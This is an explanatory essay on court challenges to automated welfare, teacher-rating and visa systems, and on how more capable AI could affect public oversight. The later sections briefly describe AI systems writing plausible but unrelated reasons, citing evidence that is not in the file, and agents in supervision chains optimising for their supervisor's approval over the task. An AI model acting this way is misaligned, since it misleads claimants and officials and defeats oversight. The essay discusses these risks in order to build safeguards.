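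Some of the less prominent recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme deal more directly with what went wrong. The commission recommended that the departments identify tribunal rulings that raise significant legal issues and bring them to senior officials, and that the tribunal's successor publish such rulings. Managers could then no longer say that nobody had shown them a ruling, and claimants with the same kind of debt could cite it.

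## What successful challenges had in common

In six well-known cases, claimants changed or stopped a whole automated system, or forced a government to reveal how one worked. In one of these cases, 16 people in Idaho won protection for everyone in a care programme of about 3,600. By contrast, an Australian who successfully challenged a Robodebt demand usually changed only their own debt.

### Idaho's care budgets

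Idaho's Medicaid programme pays for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home instead of in an institution. An assessor fills in a form about needs such as help with eating, and software called the "budget tool" turns the answers into a yearly limit. It starts from a fixed sum and adds or subtracts an amount for each answer. For one woman it started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for where she lived.

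In 2011 Idaho cut people's assistance budgets and sent notices that didn't explain why. The state refused to disclose its formula, calling it a "trade secret", according to the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represented the claimants. The claimants sued in 2012, arguing that the state had taken their benefits without due process. The court ordered the state to restore the old budgets, first for the named claimants and then for everyone in the programme. The second order was worth more than $16 million, according to the group's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults*.

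The US District Court for the District of Idaho also found in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016) that the department had started building the tool with 3,512 people's records but could use only 733 of them. One of the discarded records gave a person's budget as $24 million. The department estimated that the tool set budgets too low for 10–15% of people, but had never checked. Staff used to reconsider the tool's figures on request, and 62% of the budgets they reconsidered went up. The department then abolished this review.

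The only remaining option was an appeal, which few people in the programme could manage alone. They had to prove a need related to "health and safety", a phrase that nobody had defined. They couldn't use the assessor's scoring booklet at the hearing, because the department was protecting the publisher's copyright. The hearing officer also had no power to change a budget. When asked how the department made sure that people without family, a guardian or a willing volunteer could appeal, a manager replied, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

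In March 2016 the judge held that this breached due process. He applied the *Mathews* balancing test and ruled for the claimants, although Citron had expected claimants who asked for an expert to lose under it. The department had to define its standard, give reasons and find a competent helper for each person before confirming a cut. The department settled later that year and agreed to replace the tool.

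### Arkansas's unannounced algorithm

Nurses in Arkansas used to decide how many hours of home care to give disabled people on Medicaid. In January 2016 the state's Department of Human Services began using an algorithm instead, and 47% of people in the programme lost hours. Ethel Jacobs, who was 90, bedridden and fed through a tube, went from 46 hours a week to 35. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016) reports that, at her federal trial, the algorithm's inventor found that the state's software had put her in the wrong group. The judge restored her hours until the department explained the cut in writing. The ruling covered only her, though the department promised to improve everyone's notices.

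*Ledgerwood*, the case that stopped the algorithm, relied on a more procedural argument. Seven disabled people argued that the department had adopted the algorithm unlawfully because the public notice of the new rule hadn't described the change in how it would assess people. They said they had lost an average of 43% of their hours, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). A state judge froze their hours in February 2017. The state's supreme court upheld his order and agreed that they didn't have to exhaust the department's own appeals first.

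In May 2018 the judge barred the Arkansas Department of Human Services from using the algorithm on anyone in the state until it had properly adopted the rule, according to the department's own chronology. For the previous 15 months, an earlier order had protected only seven people.

### Houston's teacher scores

Between 2011 and 2015, Houston's school district rated teachers partly with software from the company SAS, which compared their students' progress on tests with the state average. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. The teachers' union and several of its members sued in 2014.

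Much of their evidence came from the district. It admitted that it didn't audit the scores and that a teacher who tried to reproduce one would fail. Even the union's expert, who had seen far more of the code than a teacher could, failed to reproduce the scores. The district had also told teachers that it couldn't correct one teacher's score without paying to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's result.

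In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the school district argued that a teacher's score was only "one factor" and that an official hearing a dismissal case could ignore it. A similar argument had worked in *Loomis*. The judge, in the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, found it unbelievable that the official could freely disregard the score, given the school district's targets and written policy. He considered the pressure on the reviewer as well as the reviewer's formal powers.

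He didn't ban the scores, though. He rejected three of the teachers' four claims and let the fourth, about unfair procedure, continue. The district then settled, agreeing to pay $237,000 in legal costs and not to dismiss teachers over such scores while the teachers had no independent way to test them, according to the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*.

### Three European cases

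SyRI was a Dutch system that combined government data to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Five organisations and two individuals challenged the law behind it. The state kept the risk model secret, so they couldn't show that it was inaccurate, but they won without having to show this. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the Hague District Court held that the law violated the right to private life. The judges called it "insufficiently transparent and verifiable", in a translation by Bouter (2020). They ruled that the SyRI provisions had no binding force, and the government stopped using the system and didn't appeal.

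The UK case ended before a judge could rule. From 2015 the Home Office used a "streaming tool" that rated visa applications red, amber or green, partly by nationality. Officials made the final decisions but examined red applications more closely. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, helped by the legal campaign group Foxglove, argued that this was unlawful race discrimination and that the tool reinforced itself, because past refusals made a nationality look riskier. An official inspector had already described the tool publicly, so the claimants could challenge it without seeing its code. In August 2020 the Home Office withdrew it for a redesign, without accepting the allegations, and said its interim process wouldn't use nationality.

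The Spanish government uses software called BOSCO to check whether households qualify for a discount on electricity. In 2018 Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, asked for the source code because people who seemed to qualify were being refused. It obtained the specifications and test results, and concluded from them that BOSCO wrongly refused some people, including some on widows' pensions. Two courts accepted the government's objections about intellectual property and security, but in September 2025 the Supreme Court overruled them and ordered the government to disclose the code under Spain's transparency law.

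That ruling gave Civio access to the code but didn't suspend BOSCO or reopen any refusals. The government had used the software throughout the seven-year dispute.

### Which conditions mattered

The cases differ in how much the claimants could see, whether the system stopped and who was protected in the meantime.

| Case | Evidence about the system | Did it stop for everyone? | Benefits or jobs protected during the dispute? |
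|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | The formula, its data and officials' testimony | The cuts did, but the tool stayed in use | Yes, eventually for everyone |
| Arkansas | The omission in the public notice, and the inventor's evidence in Jacobs's case | Yes, in May 2018 | Only for the seven claimants |
| Houston | The district's admissions and an expert's failed attempt to reproduce scores | The district agreed to stop dismissals based on them | No |
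| SyRI | The law itself, with the model kept secret | Yes | Not at issue |
| UK visas | Official descriptions of the tool | Yes, by the Home Office's choice | Not at issue |
| BOSCO | Specifications and test results | No | No |

All six challenges had legal or expert help. In the SyRI case, according to the American Society of International Law, this included a brief from Philip Alston, the UN's expert on extreme poverty, warning of the threat to the poorest people. Such help is expensive. By 2016 the Idaho court had awarded the claimants' lawyers $400,234 for four years' work, which no one living on a care budget could have paid in advance. The award was only about 2.5% of the assistance that the injunction restored.

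A challenge could succeed even if the people affected weren't told that a machine was involved, as long as somebody knew. Visa applicants weren't told their colour rating, but campaigners could read the inspector's report. If a government publishes nothing about a tool and doesn't mention it in decision letters, it is hard to see how a challenge could start.

The challenges in Idaho and in Jacobs's trial succeeded partly because the decisions lacked reasons specific to the case. Claimants need such reasons to get their own decisions corrected, but their lawyers can use the lack of reasons to challenge the whole system. Secrecy can also help a challenge. The Houston and SyRI judges both counted it against the government, although the *Loomis* court let the developer keep its method secret. Access to the data may be more useful than access to the code. Reading Idaho's formula, for example,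 would not have revealed that it was based on a fifth of the original records.

A judge's power to suspend the system helps only if the claim reaches beyond one person, and Jacobs's didn't. Claimants can widen a case by bringing a class action or by challenging the rule itself. Seven people in Arkansas challenged the rule and stopped an algorithm for the whole state. Organisations can also sue in their own name, as they did over SyRI and the visa tool, so nobody with a pending claim has to risk annoying the agency.

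Claimants have more time to pursue a challenge when their payments continue. In Idaho the injunction kept money coming while the department argued, so the department could no longer save money by delaying. The Houston teachers had no such protection. The union identified twelve members who had lost their contracts over low scores, and all of them had resigned, retired or moved to other work without a termination hearing.

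### The challenges that failed

These six cases are famous partly because the claimants won, so they can't show how often challenges succeed. The Houston case was one of more than a dozen lawsuits that teachers' unions filed at about the same time, according to Education Week (2017). The Houston judgment discusses three cases from Florida and Tennessee in which teachers lost. Those teachers had lawyers too, and the Tennessee teachers were challenging another SAS product.

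Successful challenges seem to have differed from failed ones mostly in their arguments. The Florida and Tennessee teachers argued that the scores were a poor or unfair way to judge them, and the courts asked only whether a reasonable official could think that the scores served their purpose. The Houston teachers lost on that point too, but they got further with the procedural argument that nobody could check the calculations. *Ledgerwood* was also about procedure. Idaho is a partial exception, because the judge ruled against the state partly because the tool was unreliable.

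A good procedural complaint can still fail for reasons unrelated to its merits. In 2025 a federal appeals court refused to let a Nebraska woman sue on behalf of people who had lost Medicaid after allegedly inadequate notices, holding that the state was immune. Her case was about the notices, not an algorithm, but immunity could also block a challenge to an algorithm.

The well-known government failures are also a selected sample. Engstrom complains that critics keep citing the worst cases, especially MiDAS, and wants research on a wider range of tools. Researchers would learn more about why challenges succeed by studying every challenge filed in one country, including those that lost or settled quietly, than by writing another account of the famous ones.

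### Medicare Advantage and the appeals nobody files

Most people who dispute a decision never bring a constitutional case. In Medicare Advantage, for example, private insurers run plans under the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, and doctors often need the insurer's permission before treating a patient. According to KFF, a health policy research organisation, insurers ruled on nearly 53 million such requests in 2024 and wholly or partly denied 4.1 million, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers wholly or partly reversed about 81% of the denials appealed.

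Some insurers use software to help make these decisions, but the figures cover all denials, whether or not software was involved.

People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case and a doctor willing to write letters, so the reversal of four in five appealed denials doesn't mean that four in five of all denials are wrong. Some reversals also reflect new evidence. If a surgeon's office forgets to attach a scan, the insurer may reasonably refuse, then approve the operation when the scan arrives.

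Of every 1,000 denials, about 115 led to an appeal and 93 to a reversal. If every reversal corrected a mistake and every failed appeal was rightly refused, then between 9% and 98% of all denials were wrong, because the 885 denials that nobody appealed could all be right or all be wrong. If an auditor checked a random sample of those 885 and found 20% of them wrong, the overall error rate would be about 27%.

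Individual wins can change little. Insurers reversed roughly 380,000 denials on appeal in 2024, yet they denied a larger share of requests that year than in 2023, when they denied 6.4%. An insurer that reverses every denial that is appealed still avoids paying for the treatment of most people it wrongly refuses, because most of them don't appeal.

### Whether the wins lasted

Within about a week of losing in court in May 2018, the Arkansas Department of Human Services brought the same algorithm back under an emergency rule. The judge held the department in contempt (Davis, *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*). The state's supreme court reversed his decision the following year, finding that the department had adopted the emergency rule properly (Justia, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, 2019). The judge's original order had only required a proper procedure, so the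 department could follow one and reinstate the algorithm.

A federal official had also told the department that nurses couldn't go back to using their discretion to allocate hours, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. In January 2019 the department switched to another algorithmic assessment tool. The claimants' lawyers say in *Medicaid Home-Based Care* that this tool found 30% of people in the programme ineligible for any care.

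Three of those who lost some or all of their care went without services for two or three months while they appealed, although the rules entitled them to keep their benefits. The department called this a mistake. The ruling in *Elder v. Gillespie* (Smith, 2022) let them sue the responsible officials personally, which claimants can rarely do. The first lawsuit had not changed how the state treated people who appealed. To settle this second one, the state agreed to pay almost $500,000, fix its appeals process and give better reasons for cuts.

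Houston's settlement was harder to get around by adopting a new scoring system, because it covered any score that teachers couldn't independently test. But it was about dismissal, and the district now uses a new rating to set pay. From the 2026–27 school year, student results count for 30% of the rating, and the district ranks teachers against each other to fit a target distribution, according to Houston ISD's *HISD's New Pay-for-Performance Model, Explained*. The district publishes the weights, and classroom observation counts for more than test results. Still, when pay depends on rank, a mistake in one teacher's rating can move another teacher into a different pay band. The judge in 2017 was worried about a similar problem, that one teacher's score could affect another's.

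The Dutch government didn't revive SyRI, but in 2024 parliament approved a broader law on sharing data between public and private bodies, which critics nicknamed "Super SyRI". The Home Office dropped its visa tool and went on to use IPIC to recommend actions in other immigration cases. Because the visa case ended without a judgment, later claimants had no ruling on the discrimination claim to cite.

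Idaho promised the most and has struggled the longest to deliver it. The settlement set a goal of having a new tool by 2019, and the court later imposed a deadline of June 2022. The department chose an assessment whose publisher refused to let the people being assessed see the user's manual. This repeated the problem with the old scoring booklet, and in 2023 the court ruled that the secrecy would be unconstitutional. The publisher stopped working with the state. In March 2025, the US District Court for the District of Idaho found the department in contempt for missing the deadline, though it accepted that the department had made serious efforts (*K.W. v. Armstrong*, 2025).

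The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026) says the department was "back to square one" in January 2026. News From The States reported that some legislators wanted to cut $21.8 million from payments to care providers, partly because the new tool and services the money was meant to support had never arrived.

People in the programme still have the settlement's interim protection, which lets them keep the budget they had before the disputed tool if it was higher. That temporary rule is probably the most valuable thing they have won in the fourteen years since they sued.

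## Whether more capable AI weakens or strengthens public oversight

The systems in those lawsuits made mistakes that a person could find. Idaho had built its budget tool on a fifth of the original records, and anyone with a payslip could see what was wrong with Robodebt's averages. More capable AI should make fewer mistakes of this kind, and it can write fluent reasons for its output. People disagree about whether this will give the public more or less control over government.

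### Rarer errors and fading skills

The pessimistic case starts from *Ironies of Automation* (1983), in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that industrial operators have to check a machine that does the job better than they do. Green makes the same point about officials. Bainbridge also cited research showing that even a highly motivated person can't stay focused on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour.

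Reviewing decisions gets harder as the software improves. If the software is wrong in 5% of cases, an official who reviews 20 decisions a day will come across about one error a day. At an error rate of 0.1%, the official will come across one in about ten working weeks, and it will probably be hard to spot, because developers tend to fix the obvious errors first. Out of 10,000 claimants, ten get a wrong decision instead of 500, but those ten have to persuade an official who has hardly ever seen the software fail.

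Bainbridge also observed that operators lose manual skills they don't use, yet have to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when the work is hardest. The first supervisors of an automated plant had learned to run it by hand, but their successors wouldn't have. Allegheny County's screeners had likewise learned to do their job without an algorithm.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) adds that skills can decline before the software arrives, because employers and workers stop investing in abilities they expect it to replace. Boughey mentions a similar worry that students who use language models for their assignments will never learn to research or write.

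Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or giving them practice on simulators. She thought the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training. A benefits office could follow her advice by having officials decide cases without software on one working day in twenty. This would give up only about 5% of the time the software saves, but an agency with a backlog would find it very easy to cancel that day.

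### A government that needs fewer people

The most far-reaching worry is that AI could replace the people who can now refuse to cooperate with a government. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve their citizens partly because of elections and partly because they need citizens' taxes, labour and military service. They compare an automated state to one funded by oil revenue, which has less need for its citizens' support. Officials also apply the law with some discretion, and soldiers and police can refuse an order. If AI did this work, elections and oversight boards might continue but have little control over the systems that carry out policy.

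Kulveit and colleagues accept that such a state might have less crime, less petty corruption and better services, which is part of why they think people might not resist until it was too late.

Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal only partly support this argument. Staff in both countries mostly kept doing the work, and the few who objected didn't stop it. But Colleen Taylor's warnings and Sandra Palmen's memo later helped establish what managers had known, and nobody would have written them in a department that had automated the work of its caseworkers and lawyers.

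Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that worsens the process but leave out feedback that would slow it. People who see their influence shrinking may organise, and he expects conflict over AI to change its course, perhaps before the most capable systems arrive. The campaign against SyRI is a small example. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that protest works less well against a state that doesn't need the protesters' cooperation. Neither side can offer much direct evidence, since no such state exists yet.

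### Reasons, comparisons and help with appeals

Caputo argues that more capable AI could strengthen public oversight, mainly by reducing the effort it takes. As agencies' work became more complex, courts, legislators and citizens found that understanding it took too much effort, so they settled for checking whether the agency had followed the right procedure. He thinks AI could make it easy enough to check the substance again.

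He is most hopeful about high-volume decisions with fairly definite criteria, such as benefit claims. An agency could use AI to replace its standard refusal letter with one written for the case. A disability claimant would learn that her medical evidence didn't show she was unable to do desk work, which jobs the agency thought she could do, and what evidence would help on appeal. The same tool could give her the deadline and the steps to take.

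AI could also compare thousands of decisions and find similar claims that officials treated differently. Caputo, like Aziz Huq, sees an advantage in shared software because correcting it once corrects it for everybody, though Robodebt showed that an agency can lose in court and leave its software unchanged.

Caputo would leave choices about values, such as how to balance privacy against security, to people. AI could inform those choices by showing legislators what an agency had assumed and how its conclusion would change under other assumptions.

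An experiment with court documents partly supports the optimists. If someone is sued for a debt and doesn't respond, an American court can rule for the creditor by default after checking the papers. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 such rulings in Los Angeles and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10% should have awarded a smaller sum, and 32% contained errors that should have been corrected before judgment. An AI assistant that cited its sources cut reviewers' errors by up to 62% and their time by up to 34%.

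Those are the best results, and they come from legal requirements that involved a lot of searching through documents. But nobody argues the debtor's side in a default case, so a tool like this could protect people who would never have appealed.

### Caputo's safeguards and what could defeat them

US federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact", while the government has been cutting the agencies' expert staff. Caputo would require an agency to keep a "Model and System Dossier" for any system it relies on in making rules or deciding cases. The dossier would record the system's purpose, data, test results for different groups, later changes and the official responsible. It would also state what discretion human reviewers have and whether they use it. People challenging a decision could use gaps in the dossier as evidence.

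An update that materially changed the results, the reasons behind them or the groups affected would require public notice and an explanation. Poland's ministry, which quietly changed the job centres' profiles, would have had to announce the change. The proposed deference to audited systems would cover only the technical side of a decision, and a claimant could still win by identifying a specific flaw.

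Caputo lists four ways this could fail, including that an AI system may write a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the result, or cite evidence that isn't in the file. He proposes checking every citation and testing whether the stated reason predicts what the system does in similar cases.

Officials may also approve whatever they receive. Caputo suggests random audits, written reasons for the most serious decisions, and monitoring of how fast officials approve cases and how often they override the software. If an official never overrides it, Caputo would treat that as evidence that there is no meaningful oversight, though this evidence gets weaker as the software improves.

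Suppliers can also weaken oversight by withholding information as trade secrets or making it expensive to switch to a competitor. Contracts can guarantee audits, and Caputo thinks governments may need to build the most important systems themselves. Finally, an agency can disguise a political choice as a technical result, for example by presenting the threshold for a fraud flag as the model's output. Caputo would require the agency to explain in the record how it made the choice.

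The tools for citizens also have problems. An agency that runs the chatbot explaining its proposals can make those proposals sound better than they are, and lobbyists can flood a consultation with machine-written comments. Caputo proposes independent checks on the explanations and identity checks on the commenters.

His proposal depends on audits becoming cheaper relative to the work they check. He acknowledges that if the cost of audits rises in step with the complexity of the systems, the proposal fails and the dossier becomes another layer of paperwork.

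### Complaints written with AI

People are already using AI to complain, and the best figures come from US federal courts. For about two decades, people without a lawyer brought roughly 11% of civil cases, not counting those brought by prisoners. Shah and Levy's *Pro Se Automation* found that this share had reached 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. *The New Pro Se*, a separate analysis of about 2.8 million filings, found almost the same rise, which remained after adjusting for earlier trends. People without a lawyer brought 41,490 cases in 2025, nearly double the average before AI, according to The Decoder's *AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare*.

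The increase came in types of case that rely on formulaic documents, not in more complex ones, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*. This pattern would be expected if AI drafting were responsible. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports that Shah and Levy also ran 200 complaints from each year through an AI detector, which flagged almost none from before 2023, 10.5% from 2025 and 18% from early 2026.

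AI detectors are an unreliable basis for such figures. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the accuracy test Shah and Levy cite didn't include legal writing. In Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same set of complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. The Stanford team therefore calibrated its detectors on filings that judges had criticised for citing fictitious cases, where AI had almost certainly been involved. With the calibrated detectors, the share of examined complaints showing signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026.

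Stanford's warning is about recognising AI text, and proving that AI caused the extra lawsuits is harder still. If the 10.5% rate held for all 41,490 self-represented cases in 2025, about 4,400 complaints would have contained detectable AI text, and some of the people who filed them would have sued anyway. But there were roughly 20,000 more cases than the old average, so either the detector misses most AI use, or many people take advice from a chatbot and write the complaint themselves, or much of the growth has another cause.

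Judges dismissed about 60% of self-represented cases before AI and have dismissed 63% since. At those rates, about 15,000 of the 2025 cases would avoid dismissal, compared with about 8,000 in a typical year before AI. More people may therefore be getting a hearing, even though a given case is slightly more likely to be dismissed.

But somebody has to read what they send. In each court, self-represented cases generated 158% more docket entries in their first 180 days in 2025 than before AI. Shah and Levy, quoted in 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System*, warn that the filings could overwhelm a system that relies on human judgement throughout. AI drafting could increase benefits appeals even more, because they are often free, while federal courts charge $405 to file a case. The obvious way for a tribunal to cope is to have AI read the appeals.

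### When one AI checks another

A second AI system is cheap to run, so an agency could use one to check every decision instead of a sample. Caputo points out that the realistic alternative is often no review. The check is less useful if both systems make the same mistakes.

Suppose two systems separately decide the same 10,000 claims, and each wrongly pays or refuses 500 of them. The office accepts every decision on which they agree and sends the rest to officials. If each system's error rate is *p* and the correlation between their errors is *r*, the share of claims that both get wrong is

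*p*² + *r·p*(1−*p*)

A correlation of 0 means that an error by one system doesn't help predict whether the other is wrong, and a correlation of 1 means that both are wrong about exactly the same claims.

| Correlation | Claims on which the systems agree | Wrong decisions accepted | Claims sent to officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5% | 25 | 950 |
| 0.5 | 95.3% | 263 | 475 |
| 0.8 | 98.1% | 405 | 190 |
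| 1 | 100% | 500 | 0 |

If the two systems' errors are independent, the second system removes 95% of the wrong decisions that would otherwise be accepted, compared with 19% if their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Yet the correlated systems look better to a manager, because they agree more often and leave officials with less to do.

A second AI system that checks the first could easily make the same errors. Both may use the same underlying model, or models trained on much the same text, and both may receive the same wrong bank record. If the second system reads only the first one's summary of an interview, it can't detect what the summary left out. Two systems that flawlessly followed instructions to average a year's income would have agreed on every false Robodebt demand. An agency can reduce the overlap by using different suppliers and giving the second system the original evidence. It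 can then plant errors to find out how many both systems miss.

Lumbroso describes a further problem with chains of AI agents that supervise one another. An agent that succeeds by getting approval works towards what its supervisor will accept, which may differ from what the task requires, and the gap can grow unnoticed at each level. He proposes that every important decision carry a statement of what would have changed it. For example, if the statement is that £300 less in the account would have led to payment, an auditor can check it by rerunning the case with £300 less.

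### The dispute of November 2026

The leading AI companies have been arguing about a much larger transfer of decisions. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 25 November 2026, reported that many people at Anthropic think humanity should hand some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Supporters argue that once AI is demonstrably better at preventing disasters or curing disease, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. The article also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they decided worse.

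Critics told Axios that this was a slippery slope to losing free will. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that people shouldn't accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive whose essay *The Silent Consensus* (2026) gives his own views, uses that phrase for the expectation that AI will take over. In a lecture reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people in the industry share this expectation because they think a takeover is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

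Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes (quoted in Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but distinguished it from letting AI complete a task such as driving a car or designing a drug, about which he had mixed views (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with his criticism of the slogans.

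Axios stood by its story, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei hadn't addressed his earlier remarks. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. As Castro observes, the stated positions are fairly close, since Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

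Software that decides a benefits claim from start to finish falls partly on each side of Amodei's line, because it completes a task but also uses the state's power over a person. A parliament could make the automation democratic by voting for it, but the claimant might still have nobody to tell that the money was her mother's. Altman and Wang call for human control, but that doesn't settle her case either unless they also specify what the human has to do besides click "confirm".
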